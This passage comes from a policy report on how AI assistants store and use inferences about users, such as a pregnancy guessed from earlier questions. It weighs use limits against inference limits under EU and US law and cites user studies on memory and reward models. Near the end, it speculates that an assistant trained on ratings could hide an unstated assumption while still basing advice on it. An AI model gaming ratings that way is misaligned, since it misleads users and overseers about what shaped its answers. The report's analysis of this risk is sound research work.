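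Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* notes that the published proposal would indeed amend the purpose-limitation rule. The amendment concerns later use for research, archiving and statistics, so it has little bearing on what an assistant tells its user. A new exception to Article 9 for developing and operating AI is more relevant. Under the Commission's draft, a company that finds sensitive data in an AI system must remove the data. If that would take disproportionate effort, the company must prevent both the use of the data to produce outputs and its disclosure to third parties.

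None of this is law yet. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an analysis by a network of digital rights groups, reports that by March 2026 a compromise text among the member states had removed several of the deepest changes to the GDPR. In early October, Stroebele Romero reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026) that the member states were close to agreement, including on a broad permission to train AI on personal data, while the camps in the European Parliament were still far apart. The member states announced their common position on 21 October in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported the next day in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that this position keeps the GDPR's definition of personal data. It is the member states' starting point for negotiations with the Parliament and the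 Commission, and the existing text applies until those end.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if they materially distort the person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. This limits use, because it applies whether or not the system mentions the vulnerability. An assistant that infers that a user is deep in debt and steers him towards a ruinous loan could well violate the ban. Advising a pregnant user to wait a year for a promotion probably would not, because pregnancy is not on the list and the required harm is high. A separate part of the omnibus, which amends the AI Act, has moved faster and reached provisional agreement on 7 May 2026, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the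 Referee* (2026).

### American rules on use

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, but some of its older privacy laws consist almost entirely of limits on how data is used. O'Reilly's *In the age of connected devices*, an essay on regulating data by its use, cites the laws on credit reports and genetic information as examples.

Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, a credit agency may supply a report on someone only for a "permissible purpose", such as a decision on a loan, a job or an insurance policy. The recipient may not use it for anything else. Curiosity about a neighbour is not a permissible purpose, even if the reader tells no one what the report says. The act also requires a lender who turns someone down partly because of a credit report to tell the applicant so, name the agency that supplied it, and explain the right to dispute mistakes.

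The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 goes further for a narrower class of facts. Employers may not use genetic information, including family medical history, in decisions about hiring, pay or promotion, and health insurers may not use it to set premiums or refuse cover. Employers generally may not ask for it either. A manager who happens to overhear that an employee's mother has Huntington's disease has not broken the law, but still may not act on that knowledge. A use limit would place the same restriction on an assistant that has already inferred something about its user.

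Neither act applies to the woman's assistant, because it is not her employer and a pregnancy is not genetic information. Another American law forbids her employer from counting the pregnancy against her when it decides on the promotion, but no such rule stops her assistant from talking her out of applying because she is pregnant.

California comes closest to a rule for assistants. Its consumer privacy law treats inferences that a company uses to profile someone as personal information. Loomba and Leong point out that the law can therefore cover an assistant's conclusions about people as well as their own statements. Californians can also direct a business to limit its use and disclosure of their sensitive personal information, which includes health information that the business collects and analyses. The business may then use this information mainly to provide what an average consumer requesting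 its goods or services would reasonably expect, and for a few other purposes such as security.

The right has an exception for sensitive information that a business collects or processes without the purpose of inferring characteristics about the consumer. A provider that only stores the woman's old questions could rely on this exception, but it is much harder to claim if the provider's memory system searches those questions for facts about her. Even then, the right allows uses that an average consumer would expect from the service, and a provider can argue that people expect a personal assistant to be personalized. Unlike Article 9, the right takes effect only when the user exercises it.

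### Conversations as material for advertising

Using assistant conversations to choose advertisements is the easier of the two cases. The woman asked about folic acid to learn about it, so a company that later uses her question to sell her a pram has changed the purpose. Nearly every factor in Article 6(4) counts against this change. Advertising has little connection with answering her question, the setting was private, the data concerns health, and the advertisements may suggest to anyone who sees her screen that she is pregnant. The Working Party thought that profiling for behavioural advertising should require opt-in consent.

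Notifying users of new terms would not be enough. In another of the Working Party's examples, a large photo-sharing site promises to share users' pictures only with the people they choose. Two years later, it emails users to say that it may use all their photos for any purpose, and that anyone who has not removed them within 30 days has agreed. The Working Party doubted that such consent could make up for so unexpected a change, partly because users had few alternative services. A user with two years of conversations in an assistant's memory is in much the same position.

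If a provider names advertising as a purpose from the start, using new conversations for advertising is not a change of purpose. The provider still needs a legal basis and, for anything that reveals a pregnancy, explicit consent.

Meta announced in October 2025 that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with Meta AI to select the posts and advertisements they see. It excluded topics such as health, religion and politics from ad targeting, and did not start the practice in the EU or the UK. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT for US users of its free and cheapest paid plans. It said that advertisers would not see conversations and that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers.

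OpenAI's first promise limits disclosure and its second limits use, but neither prevents the company from using a conversation to choose which advertisement to show. Purpose limitation requires a separate justification for that decision, even if the advertiser learns nothing about the user.

### Career advice and "personalising answers"

The promotion example is harder because the provider may not have changed its purpose. It can say that it keeps earlier conversations to personalise its answers, including advice about a promotion.

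"Personalising answers" sounds much like "improving users' experience", which the Working Party found too vague. But it also accepted that how much detail is needed depends on context, and that simple language is enough in clear cases. A provider could explain in two sentences that the assistant remembers what users tell it and uses this in later replies. Most users would understand that, and many switched memory on because they wanted it.

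Even if the stated purpose is valid, the provider has to show that a particular use is compatible with it. The Working Party insisted on comparing the substance of the purposes, not only their wording, because a test of wording alone would encourage companies to write ever broader statements of purpose. In substance, the woman gave her information to get help with vitamins, shoes and sleep. She might well expect it to affect an answer about painkillers, but she would be less likely to expect it to affect an answer about her career, where the consequences could include a year's higher pay.

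In the Working Party's closest example, a candidate fails a medical examination for a job in one government department. Two years later she gets an offer from another department, which obtains the old certificate without telling her and rejects her. Both departments wanted to know whether she was fit for work, so the purposes were similar. The Working Party still saw a problem, because she could not have expected the reuse, the data was medical, and she lost the job offer because of it. An assistant that only advises has less power than an employer, which counts in the provider's favour. But the candidate at least knew she had been rejected, while a user may not know that an inference has affected the assistant's advice.

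Good intentions help to justify a new use of personal data, but they are not always enough. The Working Party would probably let a car maker use the public vehicle register to warn owners of a dangerous fault, since the warning is clearly in their interest. It took a different view of a supermarket that uses purchase records to find customers who may need help with their weight or drinking, and sends them leaflets. Some customers would welcome the advice, but others would feel singled out. The supermarket could instead have put the leaflets by the tills or asked customers whether they wanted such advice.

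The ibuprofen answer resembles the recall because the risk is serious and the inference is directly relevant to the woman's question about medicine. The promotion answer resembles the leaflets because the assistant has decided, without asking, that a pregnant woman needs a quieter year. Like the leaflets, it has an alternative, such as a general list of things to check before applying.

So the compatibility test can separate the two answers, whereas a stated purpose of "personalising answers" covers both. How a court would rule is uncertain, since the judgments on Article 9 do not concern advice an assistant gives its own user. The provider's position is weakest on consent. Article 9 requires explicit consent for specified purposes, and a user who ticked a box marked "personalise my answers" has hardly agreed that her health may shape advice about her job.

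### Whether purposes must be set task by task

If one broad purpose is not enough, providers may have to state narrower ones. The Working Party gives some support for this. It wanted each separate purpose specified in enough detail to judge whether collecting the data is lawful, and it warned companies that run several services, such as email, social networking and photo uploads, against oversimplifying. It also noted that a purpose can generally be divided into sub-purposes. For instance, handling a claim for a social benefit includes verifying the claimant's identity and checking her eligibility.

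Critics can object that this is unworkable for a general assistant. A benefits office knows in advance what it will do with a claim, but nobody can list everything people will ask a chatbot. Requests will also cross any boundary drawn between purposes. If the woman asks whether to take a job with longer hours when her back hurts, her question is about both work and health. More purposes would also mean more notices and consent requests, which people already ignore. O'Reilly cites a 2008 estimate from Carnegie Mellon University that reading every privacy policy a person encounters in a year would take 76 working days. The Working Party conceded that long, legalistic statements of purpose can be counterproductive.

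The objection is convincing against requiring a separate purpose for every request, but the law does not require that. A provider could define a few broad areas, such as health, work, money and relationships, and use information from one area in another only if the user brings it up or agrees. Microsoft's separate settings for Copilot already make a coarse division of this sort. Most uses would need no notice because they are predictable, just as a customer expects vegetables to be delivered to the address on the order.

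For the rest, the assistant can ask when the question arises, without revealing its guess. When the woman mentions the promotion, it can ask whether she has any plans for the coming year that it should take into account. She can mention the pregnancy or something else, or say no. If she says no, the assistant should give the advice it would give to anyone with her record.

This makes the rule workable in principle, but applying it takes a lot of judgement. Someone has to decide when using information from one area in another would surprise a reasonable user, and that will often be the model, in the middle of a conversation. Breaches would also be hard to notice. O'Reilly reports that Chris Hoofnagle, a privacy scholar at Berkeley, objected to use regulation in general because violations would be undetectable. Credit reports are a partial exception, because a report is a separate document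 that someone has to request, and the agency must tell consumers who has obtained their reports. With an assistant, the woman's questions about folic acid may already be in the prompt when she asks about the promotion, and no record shows whether they affected the answer.

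## The case for preventing the inference itself

Because breaches of a use limit are hard to notice, some people would rather stop the assistant from concluding that the woman is pregnant, or at least from keeping that conclusion. Between about 2012 and 2017, officials, companies and scholars in the United States had a similar debate about whether privacy law should restrict the collection of personal data or only what companies do with it afterwards. Many of the reasons for restricting collection also apply to stored inferences.

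### Why some wanted to regulate only use

Microsoft began consulting outside groups on new privacy frameworks in May 2012. In a 2014 *Foreign Affairs* essay, Craig Mundie, a senior adviser to the company's chief executive, argued that companies collect too much data, in too many ways, for people to meaningfully consent, and that the law should control data when someone uses it. Software would place personal data in a "wrapper" carrying rules on its use, and regulators would audit the organisations that opened it. Mundie's model was digital rights management, the software locks that once restricted the copying of music files. According to MIT Technology Review's *Microsoft Thinks DRM Can Solve the Privacy Problem* (2013), companies had given up on those locks because they were ineffective and widely unpopular.

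The US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) took a similar view in *Big Data and Privacy* (2014), recommending that policy focus more on actual uses of data and less on collection and analysis. The council's task was to judge which policies were technically feasible. Its working group included Mundie and Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman.

PCAST's main reason was that nobody can reliably recognise sensitive information at the time of collection. The information may emerge only when someone combines several sources, or applies an algorithm that did not exist when the data was collected. The woman's questions about folic acid, wider shoes and sleep are an example, since each reveals little about her separately. A company therefore cannot list everything it knows about a person, let alone delete it all. The same data can also have good and bad uses,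 and in PCAST's view harm occurs only when someone acts on the data.

PCAST doubted that regulators could feasibly target "mere inference" that nobody publishes or uses, because companies analyse data internally, where outsiders cannot see it. But it suggested that a rule might apply at the "moment of particularization", when analysis first produces information about a particular person. Such a rule would require companies to track where the data came from, audit who used it, and perhaps notify the person.

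Support for use regulation also came from outside industry. Landau, in *Control use of data to protect privacy*, a 2015 article in *Science*, argued that asking for consent makes little sense when a phone collects thousands of small pieces of data, any of which may turn out to be revealing. She pointed to the American laws on credit reports and genetic information as evidence that use limits can work. But she also described a gap in the genetic law. If a woman learns she carries a gene variant that greatly raises her risk of breast cancer, her employer and health insurer may not use this against her, but a life or disability insurer may.

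### What a use limit leaves behind

*Data Minding*, a reply to Mundie in *Foreign Affairs*, made the simplest objection, that organisations cannot abuse or lose data they never had. It added that penalties after the fact do little for people whose information has already been exposed.

Brookman and Hans, in *Why Collection Matters*, worked this objection out in more detail. They listed five threats that arise as soon as a company holds personal data:

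- outsiders may steal it
- employees may look at it, as a Google engineer did when he spied on teenagers' chats
- the company may later use it in ways its customers dislike
- a government may demand it
- people who know that a record exists may speak and act less freely

Of the threats posed by collected data, a company's own rules can fully prevent only unwanted later uses, because the others depend on people outside its control or on employees who ignore the rules. Even that protection lasts only as long as the company keeps its rules. Brookman and Hans cite Toysmart, an online toy shop that tried to sell its customer data when it went out of business, despite having promised never to share it. They concluded that policymakers should consider people's interest in avoiding collection, but not that this interest always outweighs a company's interest in the data.

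Bedoya and Vladeck (2014), two privacy lawyers at Georgetown University, added that use limits are hard to write. A use limit has to name the harmful uses in advance, but PCAST itself argued that nobody can foresee what data will reveal. Views on which uses are harmful also change, often too late for the people affected. In 1942 Congress repealed the use limit that had kept census records confidential, and the Census Bureau gave the War Department block-by-block data on where Japanese Americans lived, before the government interned many of them. The bureau's role became public only in 2000.

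Chris Hoofnagle, who had called breaches of use rules undetectable, also argued that businesses would end up choosing for themselves which uses count as appropriate, and that those caught misusing data could defend themselves under the First Amendment's protection of free speech (quoted in the blog post *Data use regulation*, 2014). The First Amendment defense may matter more for assistants than for lenders, because an assistant uses an inferred trait by choosing what to say. A rule against advising a pregnant user to wait for a promotion looks more like a restriction on speech than a rule about granting loans does.

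In *The Concerted Effort to Remove Data Collection Restrictions*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2014) guessed that companies preferred use rules because they expected to loosen them gradually once they had the data. Even if he was wrong about their motives, use rules have this weakness, because a company can quickly relax one and apply the new rule to years of stored data.

### Power that nobody has used yet

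Helen Nissenbaum, whose theory of contextual integrity underlies much of the research on disclosure, made the philosophical objection. In *Deregulating Collection* (2017), she gave the name "big data exceptionalism" to the view that the benefits of data science are incompatible with limits on collection. She argued that this view relies on ambiguous terms, exaggerates what the public would lose, and is suspiciously convenient for the dominant companies.

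Helen Nissenbaum argued in a 2016 lecture that the ability to interfere in someone's life is a wrong in itself, even if no one uses it. Schneier (2016), in *Helen Nissenbaum on Regulating Data Collection and Use*, reports that she took this idea from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who calls such power *domination*. The standard example is a slave whose kind master may never give him an order he dislikes. The slave is still unfree because his comfort depends on the master's mood. On this view, a provider that has inferred that a user is pregnant already has a power over her that it should not have, even if it never lets the inference affect an answer.

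One reader of Schneier's post objected that this argument would make every citizen dominated, since governments are physically able to imprison anyone. We do not call every citizen dominated, because the law stops officials from imprisoning people at will. If domination means the *authority* to interfere arbitrarily, then rules on use can prevent it even if the data stays where it is.

This reply is fair, and it is closer to Pettit's own theory, in which power dominates only when it is arbitrary. A doctor who knows about a pregnancy does not dominate her patient, because she has a duty of confidentiality and can lose her licence for breaking it. But the reply works only for rules that someone other than the power-holder can enforce. If the woman and the regulator cannot tell whether her pregnancy shaped the advice about her promotion, a use limit leaves the provider with most of its discretion.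 The domination argument therefore gives a reason to avoid holding an inferred trait until outsiders can check what happens to it, though it does not show that a provider may never hold one.

### From collected data to stored conclusions

An assistant must read, and so collect, the woman's question about folic acid to answer it, but it can avoid turning her questions into a lasting statement about her. Participants in the older dispute often overlooked this intermediate step. PCAST grouped analysis with collection, as something policymakers should worry about less. Bedoya and Vladeck instead counted a ban on medical profiling as a use limit, and thought such a ban could have stopped the retailer Target from identifying pregnant customers by their purchases. Target would still have had the purchase records but not the prediction, so in this report's terms the ban is an inference limit.

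Bedoya and Vladeck also gave an example of regulators enforcing such a limit. Before a company can identify someone from a photograph, it has to compute a "faceprint" and add it to a database. Facebook did this for hundreds of millions of users without their permission, and regulators in Ireland and Hamburg made it delete the faceprints of EU citizens, but not the photographs. An assistant takes a similar step when it saves the entry "User is pregnant", and this step is a good candidate for PCAST's moment of particularization. The entry is also easier to inspect than the analysis PCAST had in mind, as the 80 ChatGPT users showed when they obtained their saved memories under the GDPR.

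All five of Brookman and Hans's threats apply to that entry. A use limit governs how the assistant answers, but it does not bind a hacker with a copy of the file or a court that orders the provider to produce it. A new owner of the provider could drop the limit. And a woman who worries about the record may decide not to ask about bleeding or a miscarriage just when she could use advice.

If the provider deletes the entry but keeps her conversations, she probably gains little protection against a determined outsider, who can give the old questions to another model and ask what they imply. In the simulation by Kaneko and colleagues, most of the exposure came from keeping the record, whether or not the assistant could consult it. Brookman and Hans call deletion almost certainly the most effective internal control, but PCAST warned that nobody can be sure deletion is complete when there are many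 copies on many machines.

### Three ways to write the limit

The broadest way to limit inference is to give the assistant no memory. It starts every conversation without information from earlier ones, and the provider deletes old conversations, because only switching off the assistant's access would leave the record in place. The woman's earlier questions about folic acid then cannot affect the answer to her question about a promotion. They cannot affect the answer about ibuprofen either, so she depends on the assistant to warn everyone about taking it during pregnancy or to ask whether she is pregnant. A use limit can forbid the first influence and permit the second, but having no memory removes both. She would also have to explain her job, her back trouble and her preferred style of letter again each time.

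A narrower option is a filter that removes revealing material before the system saves it, but it is hard to decide what counts as revealing. Removing the word "pregnant" achieves little, since Huang and colleagues found that GPT-6.1 Sol revealed traits about as often when its records contained only evidence for them as when the records stated them. But the same evidence often makes memory useful. If the filter removes a pregnant user's questions about sleep, the assistant may suggest the same pillow she returned last week. Kaneko and colleagues found that anonymising stored summaries or users' messages removed most of the gain in coherence that memory provided.

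More fundamentally, a filter that checks one entry at a time will let through the folic acid, the shoes and the sleep, since each is harmless by itself. To detect that together they suggest a pregnancy, it has to infer the pregnancy. A provider could let the filter do this briefly and then discard the result, but the rule would then ban keeping the conclusion rather than drawing it.

The third option therefore bans only the storage of conclusions in sensitive categories, such as health or religion. Claude does roughly this by default. Little continuity is lost, because the assistant can still remember which vitamins she asked about. The ban offers little protection against theft or a court order as long as the conversations remain, but it helps with mistakes. A saved entry can outlast the evidence for it and influence later entries, as the researchers who studied ChatGPT's memories suspected.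 Without the entry, the assistant has to consider the evidence again each time, including her later remark that the folic acid was for her sister.

The ban's effectiveness depends on which categories it lists. A list copied from Article 9 of the GDPR would leave out debt, for example, but a longer list would start to remove ordinary facts that people want an assistant to remember, such as that money is tight for a user who asks for help with a budget every month.

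### Inferences from the current conversation

None of these rules helps when the evidence and the question appear in the same conversation. Suppose the woman has memory switched off and writes that she has gone off coffee, keeps waking up to go to the toilet and feels sick in the mornings. A few messages later, she asks whether to apply for the promotion. The assistant can guess that she is pregnant without storing anything beyond the conversation, and the guess can shape its advice.

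A rule against making such guesses at all would be hard to apply, because the ability to make them is hard to separate from the ability to understand what people write. When a user mentions that her mother's funeral is on Friday, the model has to infer that she is grieving to avoid giving a cheerful reply. For the ibuprofen question, the guess about pregnancy is the most useful thing the assistant could contribute. It would also be very hard to tell whether a model had followed the rule. Predicting a trait from the model's activations would not establish whether the model had inferred it, so in practice a tester would have to check whether the answer changed, which tests whether the model used the guess rather than whether it made one.

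Inference limits and use limits cannot replace each other. Deleting old conversations can stop a pregnancy inferred in March from affecting career advice in May, but only a use limit can stop an assistant from basing that advice on a pregnancy it inferred five minutes ago. A use limit, however, offers no protection once the record leaves the provider's control. Bedoya and Vladeck said of the older dispute that it is "perfectly possible to do both", and that seems right for assistants too.

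It is sensible for providers to limit storage strictly where doing so sacrifices little. They can refuse by default to save conclusions about health, religion or politics, and can delete old conversations after a period the user chooses. Removing every clue to these traits from memory is harder to justify, because the user loses much of the benefit of memory and the model can often infer the same things from her next few messages.

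## The case for free use under the user's control

When the woman asks about ibuprofen, she wants to know whether she can take it. If an assistant has inferred that she is pregnant and recommends the drug anyway, it may have followed a use limit, but it has given her bad advice. Because good advice often depends on who is asking, some people reject general limits on use. They would let an assistant use whatever it has inferred, as long as the user can see what it remembers, correct it and switch the feature off.

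An answer that ignores the pregnancy is not neutral either, because it suits people who are not pregnant. Few people would excuse a pharmacist who suspected that a customer was pregnant and sold her the tablets without mentioning it, even if she hadn't brought it up herself.

Asking her whether she is pregnant or adding a general warning would cover that risk, but ibuprofen is also risky for people with stomach ulcers, kidney disease or some kinds of asthma, and for people who take blood thinners. An assistant has to choose which of these risks to raise, and it will choose better if it can use what it has inferred.

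One can defend free use even in the promotion example. In Britain, the first six weeks of statutory maternity pay depend on recent earnings, so a pregnant woman may have more reason than her colleagues to apply now. An assistant that is not allowed to consider her pregnancy would have no reason to mention this.

### ITIF's defence of personalisation

Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), made a recent defence along these lines in *How Personalization Drives Consumer Choice and Autonomy* (May 2026). ITIF is an American think tank that describes itself as nonpartisan. It has argued since 2015 that new technologies set off "privacy panics" out of proportion to the harm that follows.

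Castro argues that critics define autonomy too narrowly, as freedom from influence or data collection. People have limited time and attention, and they cannot weigh every product, route or article on offer. He uses the term *practical autonomy* to mean having tools that help a person act effectively in these conditions, so a system that filters options and remembers preferences increases it. The user stays in charge because she can ignore a recommendation, as a driver can ignore the route a navigation app suggests.

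On this view, inference is not itself the problem, and the law should address harmful outcomes, such as discrimination, deception and manipulation, and not restrict memory or learning. Banks infer fraud from unusual spending, and accessibility tools infer what a disabled user needs. ITIF counts the GDPR's purpose limitation among the rules that make personalised services harder to build, especially for small firms. It also opposes constant requests for permission because it thinks they make tools tedious to use and so reduce people's autonomy in practice.

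The historical part of the argument is weaker. Castro points out that people once feared loyalty cards and radio tags in products, then grew used to them as the benefits became clear. But getting used to something does not prove it harmless. Critics of loyalty cards worried that purchases would expose intimate facts, and Target later identified pregnant customers from what they bought.

The comparison with navigation also fails when the assistant does not disclose what influenced its advice. A driver can see that the app has suggested a route and can compare it with the road signs, whereas the woman is advised to wait a year and given a reason other than her pregnancy. Castro does want consumers to be able to learn what a company infers about them and how personalisation affects significant decisions. If that applies to a decision about a promotion, the assistant would have to tell her that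 it considered her pregnancy. A law against discriminatory outcomes would also, in effect, forbid some uses of a trait. ITIF's position is therefore closer to a use limit than its slogan of regulating outcomes suggests.

### Age prediction

Assistants already use some inferences to protect people. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating which ChatGPT accounts belong to someone under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) says the system uses how long an account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. OpenAI's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics a person talks about. The estimate can override the date of birth a user gave at sign-up. It can also change, so an adult may lose the adult version after months of using it. When OpenAI is not confident about someone's age, it applies the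 safer version.

That version of ChatGPT shows less graphic violence and less content that promotes unhealthy dieting, and it restricts romantic, sexual and violent role play. Since August, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), it may also guide users through the steps when they ask for a quick homework answer.

An adult whose account moves to the teen version gets an email and a prompt to verify their age. The settings page shows the account's age category but does not let the user edit the date of birth. To correct the mistake, the adult has to send an outside company, Persona, a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes these within seven days. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate and stops predicting that user's age. Anyone who objects to the prediction itself can email OpenAI.

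OpenAI acknowledges that age prediction "is not perfect", but its announcement gave no error rate. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported complaints from adults stuck in the teen version, one of whom would rather cancel the subscription than send a selfie. Errors can also leave teens in the adult version. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026), testers registered accounts as adults and used them over many days, but the accounts never switched to the teen version, even after testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. The institute belongs to Common Sense Media and takes money from philanthropy and industry, including makers of some of the products it tests.

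So the system gives some adults a restricted assistant and misses some of the children it is meant for. But it lets people contest the inference, though a correction requires more personal data than the original guess used. A misjudged adult learns of the new category, can look it up and can have it changed, none of which the woman with the promotion can do.

### Detecting distress

OpenAI also trains ChatGPT to recognise distress that a user has not named. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts cut the responses that fell short of the company's standards by 65% to 80%. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a further update, meant to catch risk that emerges gradually through subtle or changing cues. Unstated distress is an inferred health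 trait, like the pregnancy, so a strict ban on using such traits would forbid ChatGPT from acting on it.

Telling someone else about the distress requires more consent from the user. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult name a friend or relative, who must accept the role. If an automated system detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify this contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, and OpenAI aims to finish the review within an hour. If they agree that the risk is serious, OpenAI sends the contact a short message saying that self-harm came up, without including any of the chat. OpenAI concedes that a notification may not always reflect what the person is going through.

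Independent results are less encouraging than OpenAI's own. After the teen version launched, the Youth AI Safety Institute found that ChatGPT failed to refer young users to crisis support in more than a quarter of the cases where it should have. Testers also openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no parent received an alert. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. The institute suspects that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. If so, memory makes this protection possible for some teenagers, but those without a history get little of it.

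These examples are good reasons to exempt serious danger from a use limit. They are weaker reasons to have no limit, because each involves using an inference for a narrow purpose that the company has announced. A defender of free use could answer that it is hard to define serious danger. Suppose a man's earlier chats suggest that he has recently stopped drinking, and he asks for a menu for a dinner party. Leaving out the wine pairings might matter a great deal to him, but few people would think to write an exemption that covers this case.

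### What users say they want

If users are to be in control, what they would choose matters. Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States what a language model could infer from their own chat histories. Their tool linked every inference to the messages behind it. Participants picked six inferences that stood out to them, and the tool added the ones it rated most sensitive, for a total of 215.

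Participants were mostly curious. They rated 77% of the inferences as accurate, and their comfort averaged about 4 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Among the inferences they found intrusive, surprising ones scored 1.7 for comfort, while expected ones scored 3.2. They also saw little use in the system knowing 23 of the 166 inferences they had rated as accurate.

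Comfort also depended on who would use the inference and for what. Average comfort was 3.75 for the AI company using it to improve future conversations, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside tools that act on the user's behalf. This gives defenders of free use some support, since people were much more comfortable with the assistant using the inference than with third parties doing so. But "improving conversations" is a pleasant description that covers both the ibuprofen answer and the promotion answer. One participant found advertisements less intrusive than invisible changes in how the assistant talks to her, which she said is "when it gets creepy". The sample was also small, young and familiar with AI.

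For *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 ChatGPT users in the United States. Each judged 30 short scenarios in which an organisation obtained their ChatGPT conversations. The researchers randomly varied seven details, such as the recipient, the purpose and whether the user had consented. Only consent, anonymisation and the removal of identifying information changed people's judgements, while the recipient and purpose had no detectable effect.

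This need not contradict the interview study, because every scenario in the survey involved giving conversations to an organisation, and none involved an assistant using them to answer its own user. People may reject all such sharing without safeguards and still distinguish between the assistant and outsiders. For the same reason, the survey's failure to find an effect of purpose is weak evidence about whether users would mind their health questions shaping career advice.

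On average, the survey's respondents were unwilling to give a chatbot access to their search history, email or device in return for more personalised features, or even for a subscription worth $200 a month. Although 82% considered their chatbot conversations sensitive, 47% discussed health with ChatGPT. ITIF treats this sort of gap between attitudes and behaviour as a sign that the practical benefits outweigh abstract worries. That is one explanation, but the woman's question about folic acid is not evidence that she would accept the assistant using it in advice about her job.

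### When people compare answers with and without memory

Stated preferences are a rough guide, so another approach is to let people choose between actual answers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had 87 people build a profile from their own ChatGPT history and recent experiences. For each of their past questions, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 wrote one answer with nine relevant memories and another with none. Participants saw the two side by side and said which they would rather receive. The researchers selected questions where memory made a substantial difference to the answer, and kept 821 judgements.

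They also varied how strongly they told the model to personalise:

| Instruction to the model | Preferred answer with memory | Preferred answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they would meaningfully improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where relevant and appropriate | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

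Memory therefore brought no clear benefit on average, and pushing the model to use more of it made people like the answers less. Results varied widely between models. Under the middle instruction, people more often preferred GPT-5.2's and Claude's answers with memory, but they preferred Gemini's answers without memory almost twice as often as those with it. The benefits ITIF describes are real for some answers, but they depend on how well a model judges what is relevant.

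A defender of free use can take this as a reason to train assistants better, without needing a rule. Developers often train assistants with a *reward model*, which predicts how people would rate an answer. Existing automatic judges predict this badly when answers use memory. When people clearly preferred one answer in a pair, they chose the one with memory 45% of the time. On the same pairs, one language model used as a judge chose it 67% of the time, and an existing reward model 81%. An assistant trained on such judgments would personalise too much.

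The researchers built an alternative from people's own choices. A language model scores both answers on about a dozen features, and the probability that a person prefers the one with memory is

p = σ(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)

Each x is the difference between the two answers on one feature, except for one x that measures how relevant the memories are to the question. Each w is a weight learned from the ratings, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. This model predicted the preferred answer in 72.8% of the clear cases, compared with 58.1% for the language model judge. People are not much more consistent. When ten of them repeated some comparisons three days later, they chose the same side 68% of the time overall, and 74% of the time when their first preference had been strong.

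The two largest weights were unrelated to memory. All else equal, a one-standard-deviation increase in the relative number of headings nearly doubled the odds that a person preferred the answer with memory, and people also tended to prefer longer answers. The same increase in the relevance of the memories raised the odds by about half. People were less likely to prefer answers that assumed more about the user than the question warranted.

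### Controlling what one cannot see

These studies suggest that people would use memory selectively if they could. But the interviews in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) show that users know little about what they are supposed to control. Several of the 18 participants, mostly Chinese students, thought ChatGPT remembered things only within one conversation, while others thought memory meant training the model on their chats. One had switched memory on and never opened the page for managing it. That participant complained that ChatGPT announced when it updated a memory but not which memories it had used in an answer. Participants knew that the system could infer things about them but had no way to prevent it.

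They wanted to see each inference, know how confident the system was in it, and delete it. Such controls would help with a saved entry like "User is pregnant", but not with a pregnancy that the model infers afresh from old questions. Zhang and colleagues also warn that more control takes more effort, which can tire people until they feel less in charge.

People in the reward-model study could judge the effect of memory because they saw both answers. In normal use, the woman sees only the advice to wait. A provider could add a button to regenerate the answer without memory, which would be a real improvement for users who already suspect that memory affected it. But the woman may not suspect this, and two answers to the same question can differ by chance.

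Some users want more precise settings. One participant in the study by Monteiro and colleagues sketched an area of day-to-day tasks that the platform could see but not use for personalisation. One of Zhang's participants wanted to choose which part of the memory ChatGPT would use for a task. Both were asking for use limits written by the user instead of a regulator. But a setting such as "ignore my health when I ask about work" protects the woman only if the model follows it, and she is less able than a regulator to find out whether it does.

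Ratings have a different weakness, because people rate an answer when they read it, long before they know how the advice turned out. If the assistant tells the woman that she has had a demanding year and deserves a quieter one, she may rate the answer highly and never connect it with the pay rise she missed. Flattery poses the same problem. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* also left out sensitive information, so we can learn little from its ratings about inferences like pregnancy, and it cautions that a predicted preference is not consent.

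Training on such ratings could even make silent influence more common. Raters penalise an unwarranted assumption when they notice it in the text, so a model could earn better ratings by leaving the assumption unstated while still giving advice based on it. Nobody has tested this with the new reward model, which the researchers have not yet used to train an assistant.

Defenders of user control reasonably reply that if users cannot see whether a trait influenced an answer, regulators will struggle to see it too, so a general use limit may not protect people in practice. Switching memory off is more reliable because it keeps old conversations out of the prompt, however the model would have used them. A use limit also requires someone to decide which traits are relevant to which questions, and people disagree about that. One pregnant woman might want career advice that takes her leave into account,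 while another would find that insulting. Monteiro and colleagues found so much variation within each type of inference that they expected bans on whole categories to restrict too much.

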